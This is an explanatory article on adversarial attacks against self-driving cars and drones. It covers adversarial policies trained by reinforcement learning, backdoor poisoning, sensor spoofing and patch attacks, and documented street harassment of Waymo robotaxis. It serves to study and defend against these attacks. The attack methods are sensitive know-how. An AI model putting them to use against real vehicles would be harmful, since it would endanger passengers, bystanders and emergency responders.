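# Defending self-driving vehicles and delivery drones against hostile agents

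## What is an adversarial agent, and how does it differ from a hacker?

An adversarial agent is a participant in a shared environment that tries to make another system fail. On a road, it could be a driver who pulls in front of a self-driving taxi and brakes hard, hoping the taxi will swerve into the next lane, stop and block a junction, or fail to stop at all. This driver has not accessed the taxi's computers, and any other road user could have made the same moves. Researchers call the system under attack, here the taxi, the victim. The attacker can be a person, but much of the research concerns machines that learn by trial and error which manoeuvres a particular victim handles badly.

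An adversarial agent creates a situation in which a system's normal behaviour is wrong, while leaving the system as its maker released it. A hacker, in the usual sense, changes the system's code, its settings or the data it runs on.

### How a self-driving car or a delivery drone works

A self-driving system repeats four steps many times a second. It perceives its surroundings by scanning them with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and merging the readings into a set of objects with positions and speeds. It predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds. It plans a path and a speed that make progress and keep clear of the predicted positions. Then it controls the vehicle by turning the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and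 colleagues, 2021) counts three steps and does not list prediction separately. Prediction deserves separate mention when discussing hostile behaviour because the taxi's cameras can easily detect the braking car, but it is hard to predict what that car will do next.

An error early in the chain can carry through to later stages. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how an image patch can cause a false detection that disrupts planning and makes the car brake unnecessarily. Such braking can cause injuries. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, test drivers for two robotaxi companies suffered whiplash and sprains from hard braking and sudden manoeuvres, and in at least two incidents the braking had no clear cause.

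Some newer systems use one neural network for most of the chain. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the network takes in camera images, a navigation target and the car's speed, and outputs a series of waypoints that a conventional controller follows. These "end-to-end" systems may have no separate prediction that an engineer could inspect.

A delivery drone goes through the same four steps with different constraints. It moves in three dimensions, without lanes or kerbs to indicate where others are likely to be. It relies heavily on satellite navigation for its position, and every gram of sensor leaves less weight for the battery and parcel. A car can brake and stand still when the situation is unclear, but a drone that stops in mid-air keeps draining its battery, so it often has to avoid an obstacle by moving aside. In both machines, the collision-avoidance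 system overrides the route to keep clear of others. Because this system gives way to whatever comes close, an attacker can try to use it against the machine's owner.

### Learning to drive by trial and error

Engineers can write driving rules by hand, train a network to imitate human drivers, or use reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reinforcement learning matters most here because it can produce both the victim and the attacker.

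The learner observes its surroundings, takes an action (steer left, slow down) and receives a number, the reward. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used a very plain reward: plus 1 for reaching the destination, minus 0.75 for a collision, minus 0.75 for leaving the road. What the learner tries to maximise is the return, the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

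$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

The training produces a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Part of a policy could be stated as "stop whenever the light is red," but a trained policy is a neural network and contains no such sentences.

An agent that is still learning to drive would be dangerous on a real street, so it trains in a simulator, which also has to supply the other traffic. One way to do this is self-play, which *TerraZero* (2026) defines as training an agent against copies of itself or its earlier versions. The traffic therefore improves along with the agent's policy. Cornelisse and colleagues put up to 64 cars into each recorded traffic scene, all following one shared policy. At first the cars drove at random and hit each other constantly. By the end of training, they reached their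 destinations 99.8% of the time in 10,000 scenes they had not trained on, with a combined rate of collisions and road departures below 0.8%. Gigaflow, a larger simulator, accumulated 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, and *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) quotes its record as more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

That record also comes from self-play, so it describes how a policy drives among similar policies. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested self-play drivers among cars that follow a standard car-following formula, and found that even 100 billion steps of training did not close the gap between the two kinds of traffic. The paper also reports that Gigaflow's remedy works well, which is to vary the reward during training so that the simulated drivers have different driving styles. These drivers are still not hostile, because each is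 trying to complete its own trip rather than disrupt another driver's.

### Games, and why driving is an odd one

To study hostility, researchers treat attacker and victim as two players in a game. Each has its own actions and reward, and what happens next depends on what both do. A game is zero-sum, as chess is, when one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Driving is not zero-sum, because both players can win or lose together. Under the reward used by Cornelisse and colleagues, two cars that meet at a junction receive a total of 2 if one lets the other through and both arrive, and a total of minus 1.5 if they collide and get no further. Cornelisse and colleagues also point out that most of the famous successes of self-play came in games close to zero-sum.

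A hostile driver changes the game by wanting something else. If the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed,

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = -\,r_{\text{victim}}$$

then those two are playing a zero-sum game, whatever the rest of the traffic is doing. A policy trained to make one particular other agent perform badly, through ordinary actions in the shared environment, is an adversarial policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, first showed such policies winning, in simulated contests between robots. Their victims had frozen policies, that is, policies that no longer change after release, and the paper argues that this is realistic: makers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. The same prudence gives an attacker a target that holds still for practice.

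How bad can it get for a given victim? Exploitability measures how much a policy loses against its worst-case opponent, compared with optimal play. If $V(\pi,\alpha)$ is the victim's expected return when it follows policy $\pi$ against attacker $\alpha$, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \min_{\alpha} V(\pi',\alpha) \;-\; \min_{\alpha} V(\pi,\alpha)$$

The first term is the best result that any policy could guarantee, and the second is the result this policy achieves against the worst possible attack. Adversarial training aims to shrink the difference by training the victim against attacks so that it learns to withstand them.

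Reducing a taxi's exploitability to zero would not make it safe from interference. Suppose an attacker parks across the only lane. The taxi can wait, for a reward of 0, or drive into the obstacle, for a reward of minus 0.75. Waiting is the correct choice, so the taxi's exploitability here is zero, but the passenger still does not arrive. This is a denial of service, an attack that stops a system from doing its job without damaging it. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum contests for a related reason. They wrote that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game like driving. An attacker's success on the road therefore does not by itself prove that the vehicle's designers did anything wrong, and a useful question about each reported attack is whether a better driver would have escaped it.

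### What each kind of attacker has to touch

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on machines that act in the physical world, provides the most recent broad classification of attacks. It sorts them by the layer they target: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and "agentic" functions such as memory and tool use. Spoofing a sensor is an attack on perception, while a hostile trajectory is an attack on planning.

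The survey's heading "adversarial policy" covers both trained opponents that act in front of the victim and trained attackers that tamper directly with the victim's observations, which no road user can do. Sorting attacks by what the attacker must be able to access, as Demontis and colleagues do, is more useful here. This orders the attacks roughly from the inside of the machine outwards.

A hacker breaks into the software, which requires access to the code or to the vehicle's internal network. An intruder on the CAN bus, the wiring over which a car's components exchange messages, might issue a braking command directly, bypassing the driving policy. The usual remedy is to find and fix the vulnerability that let the hacker in, but an adversarial agent doesn't use a vulnerability of that kind.

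Poisoning happens before the vehicle is sold, and the attacker must be able to influence the training data. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that behaves normally at every stop sign except one with a yellow sticker, because somebody planted that association during training. This kind of poisoning, called a backdoor, also requires the attacker to put the sticker on a sign later.

An attacker who alters the input data works between the sensor and the policy, and so needs access to the data path. In the classic demonstration, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues changed the screen images that reached programs trained to play Atari games. Changes of a thousandth of the brightness range, invisible to a person, in many cases cut the score by half or more. Researchers then trained agents to resist such changes, but *On the Tension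 Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites later work in which even those agents remained susceptible. Li and colleagues list a more recent method, from 2024, that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it.

Spoofing sends a false signal to a sensor without altering the vehicle's internal systems. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, describes attacks that use a laser or electromagnetic interference to inject phantom points into lidar data, and lists both methods as means of denial of service. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes faked tyre-pressure readings that make a car stop unnecessarily. On a drone, the obvious target is the satellite signal. Jamming prevents the drone from determining its position, while spoofing gives it a wrong one. The attacker needs a suitable transmitter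 within range.

An attacker who uses a deceptive sign or patch works in plain view and needs access only to the scenery. Sun and colleagues recall an experiment in which small physical alterations caused a stop sign to be misread as a yield sign, and Demontis and colleagues describe black lines painted on a simulated street that made a car turn the wrong way. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) specifies that the attacker in its patch attacks cannot modify the victim's model, code or configuration, or reach its other sensors.

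An adversarial agent controls only its own actions. Gleave and colleagues observe that other drivers and pedestrians can affect what a car's camera records, but only by moving in physically possible ways. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. The agent does not have to interact with its victim directly. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues trained apparent bystanders, which had no part in the victim's task, to disrupt that task through the shared surroundings. They used a driving simulator as one of their test beds.

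An attacker's knowledge of the victim is separate from what the attacker can manipulate. Black-box access means the attacker can watch the victim's responses but cannot see its internal workings. Papers use the term loosely. Gleave and colleagues allow their black-box attacker to observe the victim's actions without limit, while Demontis and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who knows nothing about the learning system. The attackers in two "black-box" studies may therefore have had very different amounts of practice.

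### Two cases near the boundary

Sun and colleagues built an attack that falls between the categories. The attacker drives in front of a self-driving car, and a screen on the back of the attacker's car shows patterns that bias the victim's steering. The attacker's system adjusts the patterns based on the victim's response, which a rear-facing camera records. Both cars obey the traffic rules throughout. The attack is a diversion, meaning that it steers a vehicle or drone away from its intended route. In simulation, the victim ended up at the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attacker has no access to the victim's planned route or live outputs, but in one version of the threat model it can prepare the patterns using the victim's model or a similar one.

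The car meets the definition of an adversarial agent because it takes part in the traffic and aims to make another system fail. But its influence on the other car's steering comes from the picture on its screen. With the screen off, it is a law-abiding car in front, and self-driving cars don't choose their route by following the car in front. It seems best to call this a patch attack that an adversarial agent delivers, and to keep "adversarial policy" for cases where the movements alone do the harm. The distinction matters for defense because a camera system that learned to ignore strange images on the backs of cars would defeat this attack but would not stop a driver who attacks by braking.

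The careless driver is the opposite case, someone whose movements are harmful but not meant to be. Such drivers are far more common than hostile ones. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes of driverless Waymo taxis between August 2025 and March 2026, all serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle ran into the taxi from behind. One collision looked deliberate: an SUV cut the taxi off and, once the taxi had stopped, backed into it twice.

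The taxi has only a second or two to react to a cut-in, and it must brake the same way whether the other driver is careless or malicious. Intent matters more over many encounters. Suppose a driving policy mishandles one peculiar kind of cut-in that occurs once in a million kilometres of ordinary traffic. Careless drivers will trigger the fault so rarely that the policy's safety record will look excellent. An attacker who has found the fault can trigger it in every encounter with any vehicle running the same frozen policy. Average crash rates from traffic in which nobody is looking for the fault don't measure this risk.

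## Why study such attacks, and have they happened?

The argument for studying hostile behaviour separately from ordinary bad driving has five premises:

1. All the vehicles in a fleet run the same software, so a weakness in one recurs in the others.
2. Released software stays fixed, so an attacker can practise against it.
3. Cautious vehicles give way to anyone.
4. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything.
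5. Machine learning can find weaknesses that people miss.

If all five premises hold, a fleet with an excellent safety record may still be easy to attack. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and it supports some premises better than others.

### Shared software and slow repairs

*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) warns that once one driver finds a way to make a self-driving car crash, malicious drivers all over the world could copy it.

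Waymo's recalls show how widely a single fault can spread. American manufacturers must file a recall for a safety defect even when a software update fixes it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software had let them drive past stopped school buses, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). In May 2026 it recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. FOX 32 Chicago's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis* (2026) gives the exact number as 3,791. In November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice on the same day, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Some had entered closed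 freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) adds that these recalls included both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, so the newer generation shared the older one's faults.

A shared fault doesn't appear on every trip, though. AutoSpies counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the fleet drives about 4 million miles a week on roads of all kinds. An attacker would have to know which circumstances trigger the fault and be able to recreate them.

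A robotaxi's policy is frozen only until the next update, so the premise about frozen policies needs more correction. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that a software release on 20 August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault, which lasted eleven weeks, until the release of 5 November. Waymo did not finish installing the new release on every affected car until 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

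The update may not have fixed the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the change. Some may have happened during the twelve-day rollout. A year later, however, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place. The hand-signal fault contributed to a crash on 8 May 2026, and Waymo did not finish installing the remedy for it until 6 November.

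A weakness can therefore remain in deployed vehicles for months, even while the software around it changes. That gives a person plenty of time to practise exploiting it on passing robotaxis. A machine that learns by trial and error needs far more attempts than it could make on the street, so its designer would also need a copy or imitation of the target system to train it against.

### What a robotaxi gives way to

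Waymo's software keeps a car still while a person is too close to it, SFist explains in a 2026 account of attacks on passengers. A traffic cone on the bonnet has a similar effect. The software treats it as a construction hazard that the car cannot pass, Cuthbertson writes in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*.

"Gives way to anyone" is still an exaggeration, because Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses and into closed lanes. In the crash of 8 May, according to AutoSpies, a robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. Waymo's cars obey instructions less reliably than they yield to people and objects in their path, but an attacker only needs them to yield reliably to people and objects.

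Even a better driver would be stopped by a person standing in front of the car, because no driver should run him over. But a human driver would get out and lift a cone off the car, so the cone trick depends on the absence of a driver as much as on the software.

### Fifty customers and one dead-end street

A prank from July 2025 is the clearest support for the premise that an attacker needs no break-in. Riley Walz, a software engineer, gathered 50 people at dusk on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street, where they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. Nobody got in, and Waymo charged each of them $5 for not showing up and eventually disabled all rides within two blocks until the morning, according to SFist (2025). Walz called it the first "Waymo DDoS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a website with requests until it stops working.

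Bedigan (2025) wrote that Walz had sent 50 cars down the street, but Walz said only that 50 people had ordered one. The story comes largely from Walz, and Waymo did not answer a request for comment for *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026). Walz praised how the company handled it and guessed that the crowd of cars was much like the one after a big concert.

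The pranksters targeted the dispatch system rather than the driving policy, and the cars may have driven perfectly well. Hong describes the prank in an article that argues for treating cybersecurity as seriously as airbags. But a security system that keeps intruders out would have admitted all 50 participants, because they were customers with working accounts. Waymo's remedy also added to the disruption, since nobody else nearby could get a ride that night.

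### Can a search find what people miss?

Simulations by Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues provide some evidence on this point. Their attacker drives at the head of a line of cars on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and tries to make the cars behind collide with each other while staying out of the crash. In earlier work, the team fixed the form of the attack, first as braking alone and later as a set pattern such as stop-and-go, and used a program to search for the most damaging version. In *D4+*, the program could choose throttle or brake at every moment, and it found harmful manoeuvres that the earlier searches had missed.

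This supports a modest version of the premise, since an unrestricted search did better than one limited to patterns that people had thought of in advance. But the targets were cruise controllers that follow a short formula, not trained driving policies, and an inventive human driver isn't limited to a fixed pattern either.

### What people have done on the street

People were attacking self-driving cars with their own cars years before Waymo had a large driverless fleet. On 20 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, the driver of a Toyota Camry tailgated a Waymo vehicle, swerved across the lanes and tried to force it off the road. A Waymo employee on board described the attack to police. Two days earlier, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in the same city, as Stern notes in *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too*. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at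 Least 21 Times in 2018* reports that, in another Arizona case, police warned a 37-year-old man to stop trying to run Waymo vans off the road. Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars* counts nearly two dozen attacks over two years in neighbouring Chandler, including one in which a tyre was slashed.

A slashed tyre would stop any car, whether a person or a computer was driving. The attempts to run vans off the road are much closer to what an adversarial agent does, because they can only work through the victim's response.

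The traffic cone campaign of July 2023 depended entirely on that response. A San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel posted a TikTok video showing how to disable an empty robotaxi with a cone, and urged others to join a "Week of Cone". California's regulator was about to hold a hearing on letting Waymo and its rival Cruise run driverless taxis around the clock in the city, and Fortune (2023) reports that the activists wanted residents to attend and object. KQED later described the campaign as largely non-destructive and said it had disabled many of the cars.

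Later incidents were more violent. In February 2024, a Waymo car stopped in a street full of people celebrating Chinese New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown. A crowd surrounded the empty car, and somebody threw a firework inside, setting it on fire. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people climbed on Waymo cars, smashed windscreens and set some of the cars on fire. Police told the public to stay away because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride. Fortune (2025) reports no harm to riders or Waymo employees.

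This history includes arson because a car that stops for everyone is easy to reach, and several attackers have stopped a car before damaging it. Arson itself isn't an adversarial policy in any useful sense.

### Passengers inside a stopped car

These attacks are worse when someone is inside the vehicle. In January 2026 a man punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco and screamed at its three passengers for "giving money to a robot". They called Waymo's support line. The staff told them to stay in the car, had no override to offer, and did not drive the car away remotely. After six minutes the man moved far enough away for the car to drive off by itself. SFist, drawing on reporting by the New York Times, says police arrived later and confirmed the account.

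One of the three, Doug Fulop, has stopped using Waymo at night. Another rider, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on e-bikes surrounded it and tried to open the doors. But he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, because the cameras were recording and a driver might have panicked and made him hand over his wallet or phone.

Cases like these go back at least to 2024, when men blocked a robotaxi in San Francisco to get a lone passenger's phone number. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* quotes a Waymo spokesperson who called such events "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips. That may well be true, but the passenger in a blocked car still can't make it leave. If the car pulled away anyway, it could hit the attacker or a bystander. Standing still protects people on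 the street but leaves the passenger exposed, and an attacker can take advantage of this without understanding the software.

A stopped car can also endanger people who have nothing to do with it. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) reports that on 1 March 2026 a Waymo stopped across a road in Austin and kept emergency responders from reaching a mass shooting until a police officer moved it. Nobody had attacked this car, but a hostile agent could deliberately block a road during an emergency.

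### The Denver egg-thrower and the law

Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026, and one man has reportedly been interfering with it since then. He stops a Toyota Corolla in front of a robotaxi, puts traffic cones around it and throws eggs at it. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos More Than 30 Times* adds that he sometimes drives off and leaves the robotaxi boxed in. Waymo has recorded about 30 incidents in Denver, where it runs just over 100 vehicles. The Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor, but nobody has established the man's motive.

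Waymo sought charges in seven cases. The Denver District Attorney's office declined, calling it a civil matter. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman said. Waymo disagrees because it had to take the cars out of service and clean them. Cuthbertson puts the cost at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, while Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, puts it at roughly $2,000 for all the incidents together. According to HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a digest of another outlet's story, a former US Attorney for Colorado thinks the losses probably amount to criminal mischief.

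The prosecutors have since softened their position. Tangermann quotes the same spokesman as saying that the office is collecting evidence of possible damage and working with the City Attorney to find a legal way to stop the behaviour. On 3 December Stumpf wrote that it was still unclear whether anyone could charge the man.

San Francisco's prosecutors have acted faster where the damage was obvious. In 2024 they charged a resident with 17 counts of vandalism for allegedly slashing Waymo tyres between 24 and 26 June. The defendant pleaded not guilty, and cameras on the vehicles captured every incident, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office (2024). Waymo sued the same person over nearly $22,000 of damage to 19 vehicles. It also sued a driver for $46,000, accusing them of deliberately hitting one of its cars twice.

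In August 2025 the San Francisco District Attorney's Office charged a 45-year-old man with four counts of vandalism, three of them for damage above $400, and said it would ask a court to detain him until trial (*Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles in SOMA*, 2025). Local News Matters reports that he allegedly committed the offences while on bail in cases that included earlier damage to a Waymo. In July 2026 police in Los Angeles arrested a man after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood. He faced possible vandalism charges, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

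All of these criminal cases concern property damage, but an adversarial agent may cause none. A driver can block a robotaxi, or cut in front of it until it stops, without damaging it. The Denver prosecutors' first response suggests that the law protects least against attacks that rely on behaviour alone. However, one office's judgement is weak evidence for a general rule, and Arizona police did intervene against a hostile driver in 2018, although they gave only a warning.

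The Denver case is also relevant to the premise about frozen software. Cones stopped robotaxis in San Francisco in July 2023 and still stopped them in Denver more than three years later. Attackers did not need to act before the next software update, because the designers want the car to treat a cone as a barrier.

### Has a trained agent attacked anyone?

Every attacker in the reports from Arizona, California and Colorado was a person rather than a trained agent, and none of the reports concerns a delivery drone.

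That is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A car controlled by an adversarial policy would look like a car with a bad driver, and even a human attacker's intentions can be hard to read. In July 2024 a cyclist reached out and touched a stationary Waymo, backed up slightly, dropped the bicycle and fell to the ground. Although a test driver was in the car, Waymo said only that the event "may involve intentional contact" in its report to the California DMV (2024), the state's vehicle regulator. It would be even harder to tell from such a report that a machine had learned its manoeuvres.

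The success of cones and eggs suggests that anyone who only wants to stop a robotaxi does not need reinforcement learning, which would cost more than a cone and achieve the same result. A defence against attackers trained with reinforcement learning would therefore miss the attacks that people actually carry out if it still let a man with a Corolla immobilise a car about 30 times.

Simple methods have limits. The attacker has to be there in person, in front of several cameras, and he can usually stop only one car at a time, without making it crash or change course. Training would be worth the effort for an attacker who wanted to cause a collision without visibly taking part, as the one in *D4+* does, or who wanted the attack to pass for clumsy driving. The simplest street methods don't work on drones at cruising height because nobody can stand in front of one, so an attacker who wants to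 use behaviour alone probably needs his own aircraft.

### Should researchers publish attacks?

A paper that explains how to make a car crash could help somebody do it. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues published their code and videos of the results. Instructions are also hard to withdraw. Safe Street Rebel's cone campaign video disappeared from TikTok, but people kept sharing it on other platforms. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, a supplier of vehicle software, told Hong that AI already lets malicious actors find weaknesses and build attacks much faster. If he is right, turning a published method into a working attack takes less skill than it once did.

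Defenders have to find weaknesses before attackers do, because they can't repair what they don't know about. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues justify their work this way, saying they want designers to learn which range of behaviour is safe before a malicious driver finds its limits.

This reply is convincing only if a fix follows reasonably soon, as it often does in ordinary software. Robotaxi fixes have sometimes taken months, and the cone trick still works despite the publicity, because preventing it would mean teaching cars to ignore some cones. Publishing a weakness that is hard to fix quickly informs attackers immediately and may help defenders very little.

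Waymo's November recalls show two ways to handle a fault that can't be kept secret. Waymo filed the recall over hand signals publicly after it had finished updating its cars. It announced the recall over closed freeway lanes while still working on a remedy, but it had already taken its cars off freeways after California banned them there. Neither announcement revealed a fault that attackers could still exploit in cars in service.

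Researchers could follow the same order and tell the manufacturer first whenever a manoeuvre works on a real product. *D4+* hardly raises the problem, since it attacks textbook cruise controllers, and a manoeuvre tuned to them may have no effect on a commercial robotaxi. An attacker could still apply the search method to a better model of a real car. But manufacturers would need the same method to find such manoeuvres first, so withholding it would hurt defenders too.

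## How can an agent defeat another merely by acting in front of it?

A driving policy observes other road users, so each of them has some influence over what the car does next. This is usually desirable, because a car that ignored a braking lorry would hit it. An adversarial agent exploits this influence by searching for movements that make the victim's policy respond badly.

### Turning two players into one

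A frozen victim makes this search much easier because it responds by the same rule every time. Gleave and colleagues describe the encounter as a Markov game, in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and on what both players do now:

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu))$$

The subscript $\alpha$ marks the adversary and $\nu$ the victim. $S$ is the set of possible states, such as the positions and speeds of everyone at a junction. $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the players' possible actions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state once both have acted, and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are the rewards they then receive.

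A frozen policy $\pi_\nu$ gives fixed probabilities for the victim's actions in every state, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, like the grip of the road surface:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $a_\alpha$ and $a_\nu$ are the attacker's and victim's actions in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. The last expression means that the victim's action is drawn at random, with the probabilities that $\pi_\nu$ gives for state $s$. $T_\alpha$ and $R'_\alpha$ are the transitions and rewards that the attacker faces, and they already include the victim's behaviour.

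Only one player now has decisions to make. Researchers call this a Markov decision process, and it is the standard problem that reinforcement learning solves. The attacker looks for a policy $\pi_\alpha$, its own rule for choosing $a_\alpha$, that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_\alpha\left(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\right)$$

The index $t$ counts time steps and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, exactly as in the return of a car that is learning to drive.

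Even with a perfect model of the physics, $T$, the attacker can't calculate how to win, because the transitions it faces, $T_\alpha$, also depend on the victim's hidden policy. It has to try moves and watch how the victim responds. If the victim's policy is frozen, the attacker can accumulate what it learns over millions of attempts.

Real traffic has more than two participants. Peng and colleagues prove that the reduction still works if everyone outside the attacking group follows a fixed policy, because what happens next then depends only on what the group does. That assumption is more likely to hold in a simulator than on a street, where human drivers may change their behaviour once they notice something odd.

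### A pedestrian at a crossing

Suppose a car needs three one-second moves to get past a pedestrian crossing, so it passes in three seconds if nobody interferes. The car makes one move each second that a person at the kerb stays back. If the person steps forward, the car stops for that second but keeps the ground it has gained.

Suppose the person is now hostile and receives a reward of 1 for every second that begins with the car still short of the far side. The state is the number of moves the car has left. Once the car's rule is part of the environment, the attacker faces a tiny problem in which staying back lowers this number by one and stepping forward leaves it unchanged. With a discount of 0.9, staying back throughout earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. Stepping forward every second earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and the car never passes. A learner that began by acting at random would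 soon discover this without knowing what a crossing is or why cars stop at one.

One remedy is to make the car less predictable. Let it advance with probability 0.2 each second even when the person steps forward. Each move then takes five seconds on average, so the expected time to pass is

$$\frac{3}{0.2} = 15 \text{ seconds}$$

instead of 3. The attacker can still cause a delay but can no longer hold the car forever.

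The drawback is that the car would also move towards genuine pedestrians, who step forward too. Someone who needs three seconds to cross would face this at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$, or nearly half the time. The remedy also works only on attackers who are bluffing. If an attacker refuses to jump back, the car must either hit him or wait after all.

In this example, the rule that protects pedestrians is the weakness, and anybody can see it. A trained neural network has no readable rules, so it may also have weaknesses that nobody intended or has noticed.

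### An opponent that wins lying down

Gleave and colleagues found weaknesses of that kind in simulated robots in 2019. The victim agents came from an earlier project, which had trained them by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. They received a reward only when a game ended, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, and the researchers did not specify what sort of weakness to exploit.

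In the game You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid robot tries to run across a finish line and another tries to block it. A normal blocker from the earlier project won 47% of games. A blocker trained to attack the runner won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. A goalkeeper trained as an attacker in a simulated penalty shoot-out also never stood up.

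The attacker can't use this trick in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim toppled over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The method therefore does not beat every victim, and its results vary even among victims trained for the same game.

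To win, an opponent has to be strange in a particular way, which the attacker learns through training. To check whether anything strange would have made the runner fall over, Gleave and colleagues tried one opponent that moved at random and another that stayed limp. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. They won 30 to 50% in the shoot-out, still well short of the trained attacker.

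### What happens when the victim cannot see the attacker

In the paper's most telling experiment, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing its readings of the other robot's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game, changing nothing else. This predictably hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. But the blinded runner won 99% of games against the attacker on the ground.

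The runner was therefore unobstructed and able to run well, but it lost because of how its policy responded to what it observed about the attacker. Evidently, more information can make a trained policy do worse, although it would never hurt an ideal reasoner, which could ignore whatever didn't help.

The result also undermines the idea of ranking policies from weak to strong, because the sighted runner does better than the blinded one against a normal blocker but far worse against the attacker. Blinding a car to other road users is no remedy, since the car needs to see them to avoid hitting them.

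Gleave and colleagues suspected that an attacker can do more through its victim's observations when it controls more of the observed numbers. They repeated the sumo contest with "ants", four-legged robots whose joint positions give the opponent 15 numbers to observe instead of the humanoid's 24. The attackers won much less often. This fits the idea but doesn't prove it, because a four-legged body is also harder to knock off balance.

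If the idea is right, the risk to a self-driving car depends on its design. An attacker can influence only a few inputs to a planner that represents another vehicle by its position, heading and speed. It can influence many more inputs to an end-to-end network that works from camera images, although only by moving.

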